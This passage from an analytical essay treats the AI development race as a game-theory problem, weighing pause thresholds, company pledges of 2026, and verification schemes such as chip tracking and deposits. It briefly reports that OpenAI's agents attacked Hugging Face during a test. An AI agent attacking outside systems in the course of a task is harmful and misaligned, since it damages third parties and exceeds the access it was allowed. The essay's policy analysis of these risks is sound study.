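| Be careful (shared cost of 10) | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate (shared cost of 10) | 70 | 50 |
| Be careful (shared cost of 30) | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate (shared cost of 30) | 50 | 30 |

With a cost c of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, a country should accelerate only if its rival does. If both are careful, neither has a reason to change, so they have a coordination problem. The switch happens when c exceeds (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 20 in this example.

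*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, gives a threshold for p(doom), the probability that building superintelligence ends in disaster, above which a country should pause if its rival does. If the country builds superintelligence while its rival pauses, it gains W if it succeeds and loses D if it fails, so the threshold is W ÷ (W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Some heads of AI companies have given estimates of 10% or more, so by their own figures a mutual pause could be stable. One reader objected that a leader who hopes AI will save him from ageing may value winning much more, which would raise the threshold.

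A later RAND paper gives less reason for hope. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China and finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that in a single round each country does best by sabotaging the other.

### "If we stop, others will go on"

AI companies often give this as their reason for not pausing. Suppose a company's next system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival has a 90% chance of building a similar system if the company stops. The table shows the risk of catastrophe if the company stops.

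| If the company stops | Chance that a rival builds the system | Danger of the rival's system | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rival is equally careful | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| The rival is less careful | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |
| The rival is less careful, but may follow the company's example | 75% | 25% | 18.75% |

If the rival is equally careful, stopping lowers the risk by two percentage points, even though others will almost certainly continue. Stopping backfires only if the rival's system is dangerous enough, with a risk above 22.2% in this example, and the company's decision to stop has too little influence on others. A company can be wrong about both of these facts, and it has an obvious interest in believing that its rivals are reckless and that stopping wouldn't influence them.

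The table also assumes that only the first system matters. If every new system brings its own danger, a company that stops building removes one source of danger, whatever its rivals do. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that when the system built by the loser of the race can also cause doom, pausing can be the best choice even for a country whose rival keeps building.

A pause may also give people more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think it would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Six months helps little unless safety researchers use it well or the two governments use it to negotiate.

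### The pledges and proposals of 2026

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the idea that companies will slow down together but not alone. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, employees of leading AI companies called for slower development in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

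Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress across the industry. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take only the first step without waiting for others, and that step doesn't by itself slow progress.

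Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the proposal too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about accidents inside the companies, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

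Tan predicted that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would hardly affect the race unless it led to new rules. The attack on Hugging Face was one of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting to slow down, so it changed what the leading companies were willing to say. It had less effect on governments. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

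The Chinese reaction isn't surprising, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and insists that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States. Chip restrictions may lengthen American companies' lead and so make it safer for them to slow down, but they give China no reason to think it could safely slow down too.

Amodei's motives are also open to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In his second essay, published in November, Amodei emphasized legislation more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's proposed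 principles, including compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. If a law bound every company in the country, none could use domestic competitors as an excuse to continue, though they could still cite competition from China.

### What verification would change

The RAND example shows how much trust a country needs before it can afford to be careful. Accelerating always brings an advantage of 20, because it improves the country's chance of being first. It adds the shared cost c only if the rival is careful, since otherwise the rival has already created the danger. If r is the probability that the rival is careful, the country should be careful too when

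r × c > 20.

With a shared loss of 30, a side needs to be at least 67% confident in its rival to justify restraint, and with a loss of 50, only 40%. With a loss of 10, no amount of confidence is enough. Tan's cancellation is the case in which this confidence, r, is zero, so the size of the disaster makes no difference. If r is above zero, a large enough disaster is a reason for restraint. Inspections can therefore prevent a race by raising r, even if they change neither side's view of the danger.

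Abraham and colleagues show that when two countries repeatedly choose whether to accelerate, each may hold back because the other would punish it for accelerating. This also requires countries to detect cheating. The threat works best while superintelligence looks distant, because the ordinary profits from careful development then outweigh the chance of winning the race this year.

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that relies on tracking chips. It would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of enforcing these limits, because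 training the most powerful systems takes thousands of expensive chips and only a few companies make them. The draft's ban on research into better algorithms would be much harder to enforce, because that research needs far less equipment.

Inspections can also make the end of a race more dangerous. A leader that learns its rival is years away can take its time, but a lagging country that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything. Tan therefore wants countries to agree in advance to share the benefits. In the earlier example, an equal split would make deploying first worth −60 and following worth −55, so neither country would hurry. But a winner with the total dominance Tan expects could break its promise.

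Tan also proposes a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice what each side would lose in a disaster, which nobody could pay. But this calculation assumes that developers lose the money only if the system turns out to be dangerous. If they lost it as soon as they deployed without a certificate, as Tan's design requires, the deposit would only have to exceed the advantage of going first, which is 85 in the example. A government could impose such a deposit on companies under its control, but nobody could easily collect one from the United States or China.

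Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the proposed agreement. They also warn that it will become harder to enforce the longer governments wait, because more countries may learn to make the chips, and better algorithms will let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips.
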